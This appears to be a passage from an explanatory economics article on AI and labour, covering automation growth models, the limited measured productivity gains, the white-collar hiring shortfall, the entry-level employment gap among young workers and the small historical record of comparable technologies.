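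Farboodi and colleagues get a similar result when machines improve as data accumulates. The outcome depends on how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another (σ) and how strongly extra data improves the machines (η). If σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually do every task, and wages rise and then stagnate. If σ is larger, automation can stay concentrated in the tasks with the most data, people keep the rest, and wages grow without limit. But if data from one task also improves machines at related tasks, and those links connect the whole economy, machines eventually do every task whatever σ and η are.

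Machines could take a very long time to take over all the tasks that people do. In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, if the stock of machines does not grow, the share of tasks that people do falls along a power law, for example from 50% after 10 years to 25% after 20 and 12.5% after 40. People keep many tasks that machines could do, because the computing power is worth more on other tasks. If firms can add machines, growth becomes explosive, but wages still stagnate.

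The models agree that average income can grow enormously. They differ about wages because they start from different assumptions:

| Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|
| People always keep enough tasks that machines can't do | May rise without limit |
| Machines take over tasks faster than firms add equipment | Can fall before full automation |
| Machines can do everything, and computing power can expand freely | Level off, while the labour share approaches zero |
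| Machines can do everything, but output also needs land or other inputs in fixed supply | Fall, while owners of the scarce inputs gain |

These results could be less severe if customers prefer a human nurse or musician even when a machine is as good, which would leave some work to people permanently. Households could also receive the income the machines generate, through shares, pension funds or taxes. GDP per person measures neither effect, so workers could earn no more than before even if it followed the red line in Wynne and Derr's chart, where machines end scarcity.

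### What AI has added to productivity

None of this is visible in the national accounts yet, although AI has clearly raised spending. Companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on American data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on GDP. He found that this investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6%.

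That estimate covers demand and deliberately leaves out any gain from workers using AI. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July he had estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour rose by about 14% over that period, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the increase.

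Other economists also give AI little credit so far. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to factors older than generative AI. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, compared the 2010s with the period since 2023. The largest change was in the contribution of equipment per worker, which rose from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity, which should reflect better ways of working, improved only modestly. Mihov calculates that it has fallen in 2026.

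Economists disagree about whether recent productivity growth looks like the start of the 1990s boom. According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers see the same pattern, because output per hour has accelerated before total factor productivity, as it did from about 1996. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the two episodes look nothing alike. It says the recent growth of about 2.5% a year no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, which varies with the business cycle.

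Weak productivity figures now don't prove that the gains from AI are small. In 1995 and 1996 the official data showed no acceleration in productivity, but Daly recalls that later revisions put its start before 1995. The accounts also treat much of firms' spending on redesigning processes and retraining staff as a running cost instead of an investment, which makes productivity look worse in the early years. Furman says some firms are putting in extra hours to work out how to use AI with little benefit so far, most haven't adopted it at scale, and perhaps 10% already gain a lot. If the others catch up, he expects productivity growth of around 2.5% a year, far below the 10% some people in Silicon Valley predict.

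### The missing white-collar jobs

The most quoted number about AI and employment in late 2026 is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers.

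The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on extending a trend, and a trend fitted to other years would give a different number. The timing also counts against AI as the cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any firm had reorganised its work around it. By then interest rates had risen steeply and firms had reason to reverse the hiring spree of the pandemic, and the report names both as possible causes. Its evidence on job advertisements points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while across the economy it had hardly changed.

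### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on whether AI is closing off entry-level work. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then follow employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

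Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Young people in exposed jobs did not become more likely to lose or leave them, so the gap comes from reduced hiring. This resembles the German factories more than the telephone exchanges. In the factories, robots reduced openings for newcomers but did not displace existing workers.

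One objection to the AI explanation is that the decline started too early. Researchers who studied millions of LinkedIn profiles found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find diverging trends before 2022, especially during the pandemic. They answer that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is new. They add that it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

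The other reply is that exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a poor market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a shortfall of 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth compared with the least exposed. The shortfall drops to 9.1 points after allowing for each occupation's share of graduates, and to 8.0 after also allowing for interest rates and remote work. That last estimate has a standard error of 5.7, so it can't be distinguished from zero. This may mean that AI is not the cause. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's effect. The shortfall also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the graduate explanation.

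The sample may also miss hiring at the new workplaces that Esposito and Zhang found important, because it follows only firms that stayed with ADP throughout and includes few very small ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that national surveys show a smaller gap, with the difference from the ADP data concentrated in education, health care and public administration. They present their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of AI's effect. AI probably caused some of the gap, because young workers lost ground specifically where people use AI to replace tasks, which neither interest rates nor remote work would predict. Nobody can yet say whether AI caused most of the gap.

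Even the full gap of 21 percentage points would amount to only about 1% of all jobs, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. An effect that small is consistent with Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which found that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Nor is the record-low labour share good evidence that AI is harming workers, since most of its fall came before that release.

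### A handful of past technologies

In judging whether AI will follow the old pattern, the number of separate technologies in the record matters more than the number of years it covers. There have been only a few on this scale: perhaps steam power, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, with factory textile machinery as a fifth. People who expect AI to follow the pattern therefore have less evidence than they often imply when they speak as if two centuries of data supported them.

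Suppose all five technologies turned out well for workers in the end, even though British wages lagged for decades. If each such technology had a 13% chance of turning out badly, all five would still turn out well about half the time. If the chance were 45%, that would happen about one time in 20. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or large enough that most people would want to insure against it.

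This calculation probably gives the record too much weight, because it assumes that AI resembles the five earlier technologies. All five arrived while people kept a large advantage over machines in most kinds of thinking. As machines took over lifting, spinning, hauling and then arithmetic, people moved to work that needed judgement, language and learning. AI is the first technology to compete with people across that whole range, so the record contains no example of what happens when they lose their advantage there.

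Like human workers, horses stayed in demand through a long period of technological change. Railways replaced stagecoaches, yet the number of American horses rose severalfold during the nineteenth century because more trade meant more goods to haul to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could truthfully have said that no technology had ever reduced the employment of horses. The internal combustion engine later replaced them because it could do the one job people still needed them for.

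Pessimists have an even smaller sample, though. They rely on the replacement of horses by tractors, but horses, unlike people, couldn't retrain, own shares or vote.
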